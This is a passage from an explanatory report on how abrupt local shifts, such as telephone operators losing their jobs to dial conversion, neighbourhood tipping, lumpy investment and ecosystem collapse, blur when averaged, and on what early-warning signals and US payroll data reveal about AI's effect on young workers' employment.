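The effect on jobs was just as abrupt. The main analysis covers the smaller cities and the young, white, American-born women whom AT&T mostly recruited. After a cutover, the number of these women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent relative to cities of similar size that had not switched. The census takes place only every ten years, so it cannot show the same city shortly before and shortly after its cutover. But cities switched in different years, so each census included some that had switched within the previous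 two years, and in those cities the drop had already happened. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

Nationally, the change took almost 60 years. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of its system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, an average gain of about 3 percentage points a year, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978. For the first decade, the number of operators in the telephone industry did not even fall:

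| Operators | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73,000 | 134,600 | 182,000 | 152,700 |
| Young, white, American-born women | 52,400 | 92,200 | 107,800 | 42,500 |
| Everyone else | 20,600 | 42,400 | 74,300 | 110,200 |

The first row alone shows an occupation that grew until 1930 and then shrank by 16 percent over the next ten years. In the 1920s the telephone network grew fast enough to create more operator jobs than the cutovers destroyed. In the 1930s the number of young women working as operators fell by 61 percent, but the total fell much less because the number of other operators, mostly older women, rose by almost half.

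Cutovers explain only part of that 61 percent decline. During the 1930s, the share of AT&T's telephones that depended on operators for local calls fell from 68 to 40 percent. Even if four fifths of the young operators serving the converted telephones had lost their jobs, the national number of young operators would have fallen by only about a third. The Depression probably accounts for much of the rest, since companies hire few beginners when business is poor. National data broken down by age therefore show the loss, but connecting it with the cutovers also requires data by city.

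Local job figures gave no advance warning of a city's cutover to dial. The number of young operators was, on average, still growing in the decades before it, because cutovers came where growth had overloaded the switchboards. Other local records would have shown that a cutover was coming, since a company typically needed two to three years to get regulatory approval, prepare the equipment, distribute dial telephones and draw up new directories.

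This planning limits the case's value as evidence about tipping points. The jobs vanished at once because managers had chosen a date, so feedback isn't needed to explain the abruptness. The sunk cost of the new equipment would have discouraged a return to manual switching, but the equipment also kept improving, so the history provides no test of whether companies would have gone back. The data show a sharp local response, but they don't show that it had alternative stable states.

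### Incumbents and newcomers

Totals can also hide differences between people in the same city. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to follow more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, which is otherwise difficult because many women changed their names when they married. Operators whose city had a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a reduction of about a third. Those who were over 25 at the first census were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women still working, a cutover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

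Women who reached working age after a cutover did better. The share of young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job changed by only 0.03 points. More of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants instead. The estimate for overall employment has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so employment could have fallen by as much as operator jobs did. Employment did fall after cutovers in the cities that the Depression hit hardest. The study is therefore a weak basis for predicting what will happen to young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

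### Why cities had different thresholds

Cities switched at different times partly because they differed in size. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. In the model of Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to that number. If a machine saves s per possible connection and costs K to install, it pays for itself when sQ²/2 is greater than K, or

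Q > √(2K/s)

The threshold city size falls as machines improve and the saving per connection, s, rises. A town with a tenth as many subscribers reaches the threshold only when s is a hundred times as large. The model probably exaggerates the delay, because a small town also needs a smaller and cheaper machine. If the machine's cost, K, were proportional to the number of subscribers, Q, then s would have to be only ten times as large.

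The order in which cities switched fits this explanation. By 1940 dial service had reached, at least in part, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities, 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. About one city in nine had any dial service, but those cities held over half of the urban population. The change would therefore have looked much further along in a national count of people than in a count of cities.

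Size and differences between states together account for only about a quarter of the variation in which cities had switched by 1940. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. About two dozen regional companies made these decisions separately, and similar cities sometimes switched at different times for unrelated reasons. Such chance differences widen the spread of thresholds and help smooth the national trend.

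In the same model, a company might change everything at once because its tasks depend on each other. AT&T's operators also timed calls for billing and helped callers who were lost, and the company had designed its telephones, directories and numbering around them. Suppose a service costs 100 to run before any savings. Automating switching alone saves 10, and automating every task saves 20. Using one technology throughout, whether manual or mechanical, saves another 15. An all-manual service then costs 85. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 90, because the company loses the saving from using one technology, while automating everything lowers it to 65. The company will therefore stay fully manual until the savings from a complete change justify the investment. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that similar ties between tasks may be slowing the adoption of AI. If so, some firms could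 start delegating work to AI late and then delegate many tasks at once.

### Neighbourhoods that tip

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a neighbourhood can have a tipping point if white residents care about the race of their neighbours. Once the minority share exceeds that point, some white residents leave, which raises the share further and leads others to follow until all have gone, even if no one planned it. This is the kind of coupling in which every unit responds to the total, with households as the units and the neighbourhood as the aggregate that shifts abruptly.

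Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for such jumps in US census data from 1970 to 2000. Their sample for each decade covered 36,000 to 40,000 census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, in 104 to 114 metropolitan areas. They counted everyone except non-Hispanic whites as minority residents. In their version of the theory, rising minority demand for housing at first changes a neighbourhood's mix gradually. At the tipping point, the mixed equilibrium disappears, just as a lake's clear state disappears at a fold, and the neighbourhood moves toward an entirely minority population. A later fall in minority demand would typically not reverse the process.

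They assumed that each city had its own tipping point and estimated it in two ways:

- **Best split.** They tried every minority share up to 50 percent and chose the one that best divided a city's tracts into two groups with different average changes in white population.
- **Average growth.** They looked for the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the average rate for the city, since tracts below the tipping point should grow faster and tracts above it more slowly.

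The first method always finds a tipping point, even in pure noise, just as aligning noisy series at their largest jumps always produces a step. Card and colleagues therefore used two thirds of the tracts to locate each city's tipping point and the remaining third to measure the jump at that point.

Most tipping points lay between 5 and 20 percent minority. Just above them, the ten-year change in white population was lower by about 12 percent of the tract's initial population in the 1970s, 14 percent in the 1980s and 7 percent in the 1990s. In some cases, such as Pittsburgh in the 1980s, the curve was smooth. The two methods placed the tipping point within one percentage point of each other in only about a third of the cities, so the locations are less certain than the existence of a jump.

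Pooling the cities without aligning them at their own tipping points would hide most of this abruptness. In the 1970s, the estimated tipping points had a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. If they were normally distributed, a 12-point drop in every city would appear in the pooled data as a decline of at most half a point per percentage point of minority share.

The same blurring can happen within a city. Card and colleagues warn that a jump will look like a steep slope if a city's neighbourhoods have different tipping points, or if census boundaries do not match the neighbourhoods people have in mind. Their results suggest a boundary mismatch. In the 1970s the drop was about 31 points in tracts where none of the nearest tracts had passed the tipping point, and close to zero where at least one had. Card and colleagues suggest that people living near a boundary count homes on the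 other side as part of their neighbourhood. Even detailed data can therefore miss a local shift if their boundaries do not match the area where it happens.

The evidence is stronger for a break in growth than for a mass departure. A drop of 12 points over ten years is far short of complete turnover. Where open land remained, builders put up much less new housing once a tract had passed its tipping point, so part of the drop came from white families who never moved in. In the most built-up tracts in the 1990s, the white population dropped by 4.7 points at the tipping point and the minority population rose by the same amount. The study also does not test what happens when minority demand falls, so resistance to reversal remains a prediction of the theory.

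Easterly, in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, tested Schelling's model on census tracts from the same period and found that it largely failed. More white residents left mostly white neighbourhoods than left mixed ones. Differences between cities could make a pooled pattern look smooth, but would not by themselves produce this pattern of departures. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measures. Card and colleagues follow the number of white residents, and describe Easterly's earlier work on the same data as following the minority share. That share can rise when minority families move into new homes, even if no white resident leaves.

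Tipping points also seem to move. Blair (2017), in *Outside Options (Now) More Important than Race in Explaining Tipping Points*, estimated that the typical tipping point of a census tract rose from 15 percent minority in 1970 to 42 percent in 2010. Card and colleagues had found higher tipping points in cities with more tolerant white residents, but Blair found that differences between metropolitan areas depended less on racial attitudes than on where else white households could live. If tipping points move this much, aligning cities by those of an earlier decade will blur the jumps in a later one. Tipping has not necessarily disappeared, though, since Kollmann, Marsiglio and Suardi (2018) cite work by Caetano and Maheshri that found Los Angeles schools susceptible to it between 1995 and 2012.

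### Investment in bursts

Factories invest repeatedly, whereas a city's telephone service switches to dial only once. *An Analytic Theory of Frictional Firm Dynamics* (Carvalho and Lee, 2026) reports that data on individual businesses consistently show investment to be lumpy and infrequent. The usual explanation is that a firm pays a fixed cost whenever it invests, however small the amount, so it is cheaper to let equipment fall behind for a while and then catch up all at once.

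Suppose there are 1,000 plants of equal size. Each invests only when its capital is 20 percent below its target, and then closes the whole gap. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent and every target gradually rises by 2 percent, 100 plants reach the 20 percent gap. Each adds 20 percent to its capital, so total capital grows by 2 percent, the same as if every plant had added 2 percent.

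This works only because the gaps are evenly spread. If 50 plants are close to the limit instead of 100, the same rise in targets adds only 1 percent to total capital, and if 200 are close, it adds 4 percent. National investment can still look smooth, but its response to a change depends on how many plants were already close to the limit. Economists call this state dependence. In *Aggregation in Heterogeneous-Firm Models*, Koby and Wolf (2020) recount Caballero and Engel's argument that in a recession most firms already have about as much capital as they want, so extra stimulus leads few of them to invest.

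Khan and Thomas reached a different conclusion, because in their model prices remove this difference too. When unusually many firms want to invest, interest rates rise and some firms wait, and when few want to invest, rates fall and others invest. Winberry built a similar model in which the difference remains. Koby and Wolf trace the disagreement to how strongly investment responds to the cost of capital.

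A simplified calculation shows why this number matters. Suppose that at unchanged interest rates, firms would raise investment by d percent. Each percentage point on the interest rate r lowers the investment firms want by b percent and raises the supply of savings available for investment by s percent. Demand and supply balance when d − br = sr, which gives r = d/(s + b). Investment therefore rises by

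d × s/(s + b)

If b is very large, almost none of the original change remains. The table uses the values of b that Koby and Wolf report, with s set to 5 only for illustration. The third column gives the change in the interest rate that would fully offset a 10 percent difference in how much firms want to invest.

| Source of b | b | Offsetting change in interest rate | Share of change that survives if s = 5 |
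|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Thomas's model | almost 500 | 0.02 points | 1% |
| Winberry's model | about 7 | 1.4 points | 42% |
| Koby and Wolf's estimate | about 5 | 2 points | 50% |

(For Winberry's model, Koby and Wolf put the offsetting change at almost 2 points, although 10 divided by 7 is about 1.4.)

Koby and Wolf estimate how sensitive investment is to interest rates by comparing how different firms responded to temporary US tax breaks for investment in 2001 to 2004 and 2008 to 2010. Such comparisons leave out any effect of the tax breaks on prices throughout the economy. This is usually a weakness, but it is an advantage here because the question is how firms respond when prices are given. Translating a response to taxes into a response to interest rates requires some theory, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 100 to be consistent with the strong smoothing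 in Khan and Thomas's model. When sensitivity is low, Koby and Wolf find that cutting interest rates raises investment less in a recession than in normal times.

Carvalho and Lee prove that in their model, fixed costs must change total investment, total output, or both. Even if total investment were the same as in an economy without fixed costs, output would be lower because some of the capital would be in the wrong firms. They also find that a bad shock reduces investment by more than an equally large good shock raises it. Fixed costs make total investment more sensitive to interest rates in percentage terms, partly because the total is smaller when some firms don't invest. A change of 10 is 10 percent of a total of 100, but 12.5 percent of a total of 80.

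This seems to conflict with Koby and Wolf's simplest model, in which price changes eliminate all state dependence if doubling a firm's inputs always doubles its output. Carvalho and Lee make the same assumption about production but add a cost that grows with the square of investment. That cost keeps active firms from investing more to make up for inactive ones. The proof rules out an effect of exactly zero, but the effect could still be small, and its size has to be estimated from measurements like those from the tax breaks.

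Averaging smooths total investment without changing any plant's behaviour, but only if plants invest at different times. It therefore fails when one event pushes many of them over the limit together. Prices can spread out investment even after such an event, because some plants wait when capital becomes expensive.

In the earlier model, where each unit responds to F + Jp, a price that rises as more units switch corresponds to a negative J. With a standard deviation of 10 and J at −25, the aggregate rises by at most 2 points for each unit of F, compared with 4 points when J is zero. If something held the price fixed, the maximum rise per unit of F would therefore double, even though the units and their thresholds had not changed.

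## Do early-warning signals survive averaging?

Early-warning signals survive averaging only if many units approach their thresholds at the same time. If the thresholds are staggered, units can collapse one after another while the signals in the average stay flat.

A simple model of a single unit shows why. Let z be the unit's distance from its resting state. The unit recovers at rate k while random shocks of size s keep disturbing it:

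dz = −kz dt + s dW

The term dW stands for shocks that have no memory of earlier ones. A unit that follows this equation fluctuates with

variance = s²/(2k)

lag-1 autocorrelation = e^(−k)

Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between successive observations, here one unit of time apart. As the unit nears its threshold, k falls. If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The autocorrelation is higher because 90 percent of a disturbance now remains at the next observation.

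Now average 100 such units whose shocks are independent. The variance of the average is the sum of the units' variances divided by 100². Its autocorrelation is the mean of the units' autocorrelations, weighted by their variances. If some units have slowed to a k of 0.1 and the others still have a k of 1, the average behaves as follows:

| Units near their thresholds | Variance of the average, relative to none | Autocorrelation of the average |
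|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 |

One unit on the verge of collapse raises the variance of the average by 9 percent and its autocorrelation by 0.05. With 100 observations, both changes are about half a standard error, since the standard error is about 16 percent for the variance and 0.09 for the autocorrelation. The rise in autocorrelation would reach two standard errors only with about 1,400 observations, or nearly 120 years of monthly data.

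If all 100 units slow down together, the average shows the full early-warning signal. Ten slowing units are enough to raise its autocorrelation by three standard errors, because slow units fluctuate most and so dominate the average.

### Units that collapse one after another

Suppose the thresholds are evenly spaced and the driver rises steadily, so that five of the 100 units are always close to collapse. As each unit collapses and settles into its new state, where it recovers quickly again, another comes close to collapse. The autocorrelation of the average therefore stays near 0.55. That is higher than the healthy value of 0.37, but anyone whose records begin after the first collapse would take it for normal.

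If the thresholds follow a bell curve, the signal in the average rises too late, peaking when about half the units have already collapsed. In the earlier example, the mean threshold is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. If a unit counts as close when the driver is less than 2 below its threshold, about one unit in 100 is close when the driver reaches 30, five are close at 40 and eight at 50. The collapses also give the average a trend, which raises autocorrelation unless the analyst removes the trend first.

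Early-warning signals survive averaging more easily when thresholds are clustered. In *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2022) simulated networks of units that each had two stable states, and slowly strengthened the coupling between units. In ten of the 23 networks, the units clearly tipped in batches separated by quiet periods. The autocorrelation, calculated for each unit and then averaged, tended to rise before a batch tipped and fall afterwards.

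MacLaren and colleagues found that the quality of the warning depended on which units they watched. Five units that had not yet tipped but received strong input from their neighbours gave good warnings. Five random units did not, and neither did the units that had already tipped. When the researchers reversed the direction of the shift, the best units to watch were those with the weakest input. Their main analysis covers only stretches of at least 15 steps without a tip, so it provides less evidence about systems with evenly spread thresholds. However, the five well-chosen units also did well when the analysis included every transition.

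### Shared shocks

Real units often face the same weather or business cycle. If all units receive identical shocks, two units with recovery rates k₁ and k₂ have a covariance of s²/(k₁ + k₂). *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) uses a more general formula for networks, of which this is a special case.

A single failing unit is even harder to detect under shared shocks. If one unit in 100 slows down, the variance of the average rises by only 1.7 percent and its autocorrelation by 0.01, because the fluctuations of the 99 healthy units no longer cancel and their combined effect is much larger than that of the slow unit. If all units slow down, however, the signal is as strong as before and easier to measure, because the variance of the average is 100 times what it is under independent shocks.

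Shared shocks can also cause false alarms. If the weather becomes more variable, the variance of the average rises even though every unit recovers as fast as before. If good and bad years start to come in longer runs, the autocorrelation rises too. Where records exist for each unit, subtracting the average from every record reduces this problem because it removes whatever affects all units equally. A unit that recovers slowly then stands out.

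When units are coupled, however, Masuda shows that one joint pattern of fluctuation typically grows much larger than all others as the network nears its tipping point. This pattern will show in the average if it moves the units in the same direction, but if it moves some up and others down, it may cancel in the average and show only in the differences between units. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (2025) therefore explores whether covariances between units give better warnings than the variances of single units.

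### Calculating the signal before averaging

Instead of analysing an average, one can calculate the indicator for every unit and look at the upper end of the distribution. In the example with independent shocks, the slow unit's estimated autocorrelation would be near 0.9. The highest estimate among the 99 healthy units would be about 0.6 by chance, so the slow unit is easy to spot. But it would raise the mean of all 100 estimates by only 0.005.

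*Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2024) reviews satellite studies of vegetation that calculate a trend in autocorrelation for each grid cell. In the Amazon, these studies show a widespread loss of resilience since the early 2000s, greatest in the drier parts of the forest and near human activity. In northern forests, gains and losses lie side by side and would partly cancel out in a single average. Worldwide, the share of land losing resilience has grown since the 1990s.

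Tree rings show the same kind of divergence on a smaller scale. *Contrasting patterns of water use efficiency and annual radial growth* examines beech growth at four sites in Italy from 1965 to 2014. Autocorrelation rose at two sites, fell at one and had no clear trend at the fourth, while the standard deviation rose at all four. In the simple model, autocorrelation depends only on the recovery rate, whereas variance also depends on the size of the shocks. Larger shocks are therefore a more likely explanation than slower recovery at the two sites where only the standard deviation rose.

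A grid cell still averages whatever lies inside it. Most satellite studies of resilience use sensors with large pixels that mix different kinds of vegetation. In *Physiological fidelity of a satellite-derived forest resilience indicator in the Amazon*, Song, Knighton and colleagues (2026) used 30-metre pixels, small enough to match to nine forest plots with field data. For each plot, they compared autocorrelation with the trees' hydraulic safety margin, which measures how far they are from damage to their water transport in the dry season. Plots with a wider margin had lower autocorrelation, as expected if they recover faster. The margin explained up to 57 percent of the variation between plots, and up to 83 percent when combined with a measure of long-term water shortage.

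This is evidence that the satellite signal reflects something real in the trees, but the result depends on choices made in the analysis. The relationship was strong with one observation every two months and weak with monthly or quarterly ones. It also depended on the length of the time window and on which measure of vegetation the researchers calculated from reflected light. Song and colleagues tried seven such measures, three sampling intervals and windows of one to seven years, about 150 combinations in all. With only nine plots, some of these would give a strong correlation by chance.

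### Signals from a single snapshot

Long records are rare, so ecologists have looked for signals that need only one observation of each unit at a time. Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues (2014), in *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, describe three that apply to most landscapes without regular patterns:

- **Spatial variance.** Slow recovery leads to larger fluctuations, so units differ more from one another at any given moment.
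- **Spatial skewness.** Disturbances toward the other stable state take longer to fade than disturbances away from it, so the distribution of units becomes lopsided.
- **Spatial correlation.** When units recover slowly, exchange with neighbours has more time to make them alike.

They tested these signals on simulated landscapes that turn from vegetation to desert, using ten snapshots from each model. In a model that tracks the density of plants, variance and correlation rose and skewness fell before the collapse, as theory predicts. In a model that records only whether plants are present, variance rose and then fell just before the collapse. A third model produced regular patterns, whose shape is a better guide than these signals. As conditions worsen, gaps in the vegetation give way to labyrinths and then to isolated spots.

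To test whether a signal could be due to chance, researchers often shuffle the cells of the map and recalculate the signal. This works for correlation but not for variance or skewness, which stay the same however the cells are arranged. Kéfi and colleagues therefore divide both the real and the shuffled map into blocks and replace each block with its average. In a shuffled map, the averages of 25-cell blocks have about a twenty-fifth of the original variance. If the real map's averages keep much more of the variance than that, its cells form a pattern.

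However, Seekell and Dakos (2015), in *Heteroskedasticity as a leading indicator of desertification in spatially explicit data*, found that block averages smooth away relationships between neighbouring cells and make the correlation signal erratic. In simulations with regular patterns, the trend in correlation depended on when monitoring began: it was weakly positive over all ten snapshots but negative without the first. An indicator of how strongly local variability clusters in space rose more steadily.

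In all of these simulations, the landscape shifts as a whole. If units instead shift one by one, spatial variance rises until half of them have shifted, simply because the old and new states differ. An analyst could easily mistake this rise for a warning of a future collapse, when it comes from collapses that have already happened.

### When units differ from the start

Even before any unit shifts, permanent differences between units can mask an early-warning signal measured from a single snapshot. Masuda proves that the expected spatial variance is the sum of the variance of the units' resting states and the variance due to fluctuations around them. Only the variance due to fluctuations reflects slowing down.

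Suppose the resting states have a variance of 4 and the fluctuations add 0.5, for a total of 4.5. If every unit's recovery rate halves, the fluctuations add 1 instead. But if the variance of the resting states has meanwhile fallen to 3, the total drops to 4, so the signal falls even though every unit is closer to its threshold.

This happens in simulations. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, tested six snapshot signals on 35 networks, using models of species that help each other, epidemics, gene activity and generic units with two stable states. They counted a signal as successful if it rose at least twice as steeply just before the first tip as it had far from it, or if it turned from falling to rising at least as steeply. Pure noise would pass this test about one time in five. The spatial standard deviation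 did about as well as the variance, and the other results were:

| Signal | What it measures across units | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by the mean | 76% |
| Skewness | Lopsidedness | 69% |
| Variance | Spread | 54% |
| Moran's I | Similarity of connected units | 48% |
| Kurtosis | Weight of extreme values | 42% |

No signal was best in all situations. On one network, the coefficient of variation rose steadily as stronger coupling pushed the units toward a tipping point. When weaker coupling pushed them toward tipping in the opposite direction, it fell for most of the approach, because units that influence each other less also differ less. When it succeeded, units with many connections had moved away from the others first, which widened the spread. Slower recovery was not the main cause. Skewness did well on irregular networks like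 this one but succeeded in only two of ten scenarios on a regular grid, the setting of most earlier research.

Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, improved the warning from variance by recording each unit's state far from the tipping point and subtracting it from all later observations. In eight of ten scenarios, the variance of these differences rose increasingly steeply before the first tip in at least 85 percent of 40 networks. In the worst scenario, it did so in 60 percent. A single snapshot of all units also gave a better warning than 200 observations of one unit. Skewness, kurtosis and Moran's I remained unreliable even after the baseline was subtracted.

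Bandara and colleagues found that watching a random fifth of the units worked almost as well as watching all of them. This probably would not hold when units collapse at different times, since a random fifth has an 80 percent chance of missing the one unit about to shift. Both sets of network tests stop at the first tip and include only simulations in which a tip occurs, so they measure how often a signal misses a collapse but not how often it gives a false alarm. The correction also requires records from a time when all units were far from their thresholds.

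Real landscapes add problems that simulations leave out. Nijp and colleagues re-examined the Serengeti, where an earlier study had found snapshot signals along a rainfall gradient that seemed to warn of a change from grassland to forest. They found that the vegetation map largely matched a soil map, with forest mostly confined to clay soils in valleys and loamy soils on higher ground. The pattern may therefore come from the soil rather than a loss of resilience. In Sudan, they found thinner tree cover around scattered homesteads, which are small enough to overlook in a large satellite study.

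The choice of categories can matter as much. About a third of another Sudanese landscape was probably covered with herbaceous plants, and the rest was woodland or bare soil. Vegetation covers 80 percent of the area if this third counts as vegetated and 47 percent if it counts as bare. The skewness signal differs by more than 100 percent between the two versions of the map.

### How fine the observations must be

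According to Lenton and colleagues, detecting spatial early-warning signals requires observing a system at a resolution at least as fine as the scale at which its reinforcing feedbacks act.

If plants support each other only within plots 30 metres wide, a pixel 300 metres wide averages 100 plots, so one plot near collapse barely changes the pixel's autocorrelation. Similarly, a single office's growing dependence on AI would barely show in a national figure. But the feedback behind a possible collapse of the Atlantic currents spans an ocean basin, so coarse data are sufficient, and averaging can even help by removing local noise.

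The interval between observations must also be shorter than the time the system takes to recover, and the record must last as long as the driver takes to change. Vegetation recovers within months, so satellite records of a few decades can be long enough. Ice sheets can take thousands of years to recover, but the longest satellite records cover only about 50 years.

Following the rule does not guarantee a warning, and finer data are not always better. Nijp and colleagues point out that in very detailed images, shadows and differences in lighting create variation unrelated to the vegetation. Newer, sharper sensors also have shorter records. The rule is useful only to someone who already knows what the feedback is and how far it reaches.

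### Failures within a single unit

Even a perfectly chosen unit may give no usable signal, most often because its record is too short. With 20 observations, the standard error of an autocorrelation of 0.37 is about 0.21, so the estimate could easily be anywhere between 0 and 0.8. MacLaren and colleagues recommend at least 50 observations for a reliable standard deviation, which would still leave an error of about 10 percent. All 50 should come from a period when the driver hardly changes, and few ecosystem records meet that requirement.

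Changes in measurement can also look like changes in resilience. If a sensor adds random errors, the measured autocorrelation is

true autocorrelation × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose a forest has a true autocorrelation of 0.6 and a true variance of 1. A sensor with an error variance of 1 would measure an autocorrelation of 0.30, and a better one with an error variance of 0.25 would measure 0.48. A record that switched from the first sensor to the second would show a large rise in autocorrelation although the forest had not changed, but the measured variance would fall from 2 to 1.25. Lenton and colleagues recommend checking whether the two indicators move together, because both should rise before a real tipping point.

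Even a long, consistent record gives no warning of a shift caused by a sudden shock or a fast-moving driver. Slowing down can also occur without a shift, so a loss of resilience is a warning only where there is independent evidence that the system can tip.

The most reliable approach is to disturb a unit and time its recovery. Van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances*, simulated this for large landscapes by removing all vegetation from 1 to 5 percent of the area. Recovery became slower as grazing pressure brought the landscape closer to collapse. The trend also appeared when growing conditions varied from place to place, but individual results then varied so much that only the average of many disturbances was informative.

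The method is most dangerous close to the tipping point, when its result matters most. There, a cleared area sometimes spread until the whole landscape collapsed, especially if the area was large or plants dispersed slowly. In landscapes made up of separate patches, a cleared patch could also stay bare without spreading. Accidental disturbances such as fires and storms can provide the same information without that added risk, if someone records the recovery of each affected place separately.

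## What do current measures of AI use show at different levels of detail?

Employees at a bank branch might read payslips, write to customers and decide on loans. If an AI system could do most of these tasks, the branch's jobs are highly exposed to AI, even if nobody there has ever tried it. If the employees draft letters with a chatbot, the branch uses AI. If a system reads the payslips and scores each application without human help, the branch has handed over whole tasks, though a loan officer may still make every decision.

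If the bank then changes one rule so that the system's score decides each application unless the applicant appeals, authority over loans passes from the officer to the system. Exposure, use and the share of tasks handed over could all stay the same. A local collapse of human control would be a change in authority, but most published series measure exposure, use or the handover of tasks instead. The most detailed series cover the United States.

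### Jobs exposed to AI

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use payroll records to compare jobs with different exposure to AI. The August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, according to ratings from the model GPT-4. The results change a great deal from one level of detail to the next:

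| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Workers aged 22–25 | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, most exposed fifth, South | −7% |
| Aged 22–25, most exposed fifth, West | −21% |

If employment among young workers in the two fifths most exposed to AI had kept pace with the rest of their age group, 110 would now have jobs for every 100 who did in 2022. The actual number is 89, which is 19 percent lower. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

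This barely shows in the totals. Exposed occupations held about 57 percent of the youngest group's jobs, so their decline took about 6 points off that group's employment, and growth in other occupations restored about 4. In a similar sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates every month, the whole age group held only 7.4 percent of all jobs in November 2022, so exposed young workers were about 4 percent of the workforce. If their jobs had grown by 10 percent instead of shrinking by 11, total employment would have risen by about 7 percent instead of 6.

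Even the most detailed rows are averages. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, about 30 percent still added young workers, compared with about 60 percent in the least exposed fifth.

The shortfall has grown steadily, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. It would probably look steady even if individual firms had acted abruptly, because it comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Suppose a firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25, with 25 of each age, and suddenly stops hiring people that young. If nobody quits, 25 of them turn 26 each year, so the group takes four years to disappear even though the decision was abrupt. Hiring figures for individual firms would show the sudden stop at once, but the main results combine many firms.

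How much of this is due to AI is uncertain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no causal claim. They are fairly open about what weakens the case:

- **Earlier trends.** Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall merely undid the pandemic boom. The other 17 came after November 2022, when the relative position was roughly back to its earlier level.
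- **Education.** The most exposed fifth lost 18 points relative to the least exposed. Once the comparison takes account of the share of college graduates in each occupation, the estimate drops to 9 points and is only marginally significant. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021, it drops from 19 points to 6 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. This adjustment may remove too much, since AI may be replacing exactly the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
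- **National surveys.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error includes zero.

Averaging partly explains why the payroll data and the national survey disagree. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, the payroll data show exposed young workers 7 points behind, while the survey shows them 25 points ahead. The survey's small overall gap therefore combines large differences in opposite directions. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may also explain part of the disagreement. Without weights, the survey's overall gap is 4.7 points.

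Other researchers find different causes or no effect. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and weak hiring of young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline in the share of new hires who were young. They think the results differ because of the data. Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared. However, Tucker's analysis of government employment records shows a similar pattern by age and industry.

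In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. This can be reconciled with the payroll data, because total employment grew in those data too, and an executive whose firm hired four graduates instead of five might reasonably report no effect.

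These figures measure employment, not how much firms delegate to AI. A firm may hire fewer beginners because AI does their work, because AI helps senior employees do it, or because the firm expects AI to do it soon. It may also hand decisions to AI without cutting jobs, as the bank did by changing its rule. The closest link to delegation is that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users of the AI model Claude tend to hand over whole tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in this tendency was associated with a decline of about 10 percent, while collaborative use of AI showed no such relationship for young workers.

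### Firms that use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to figures compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The national increase was gradual, with the share never rising by more than 1.1 percentage points from one survey to the next.

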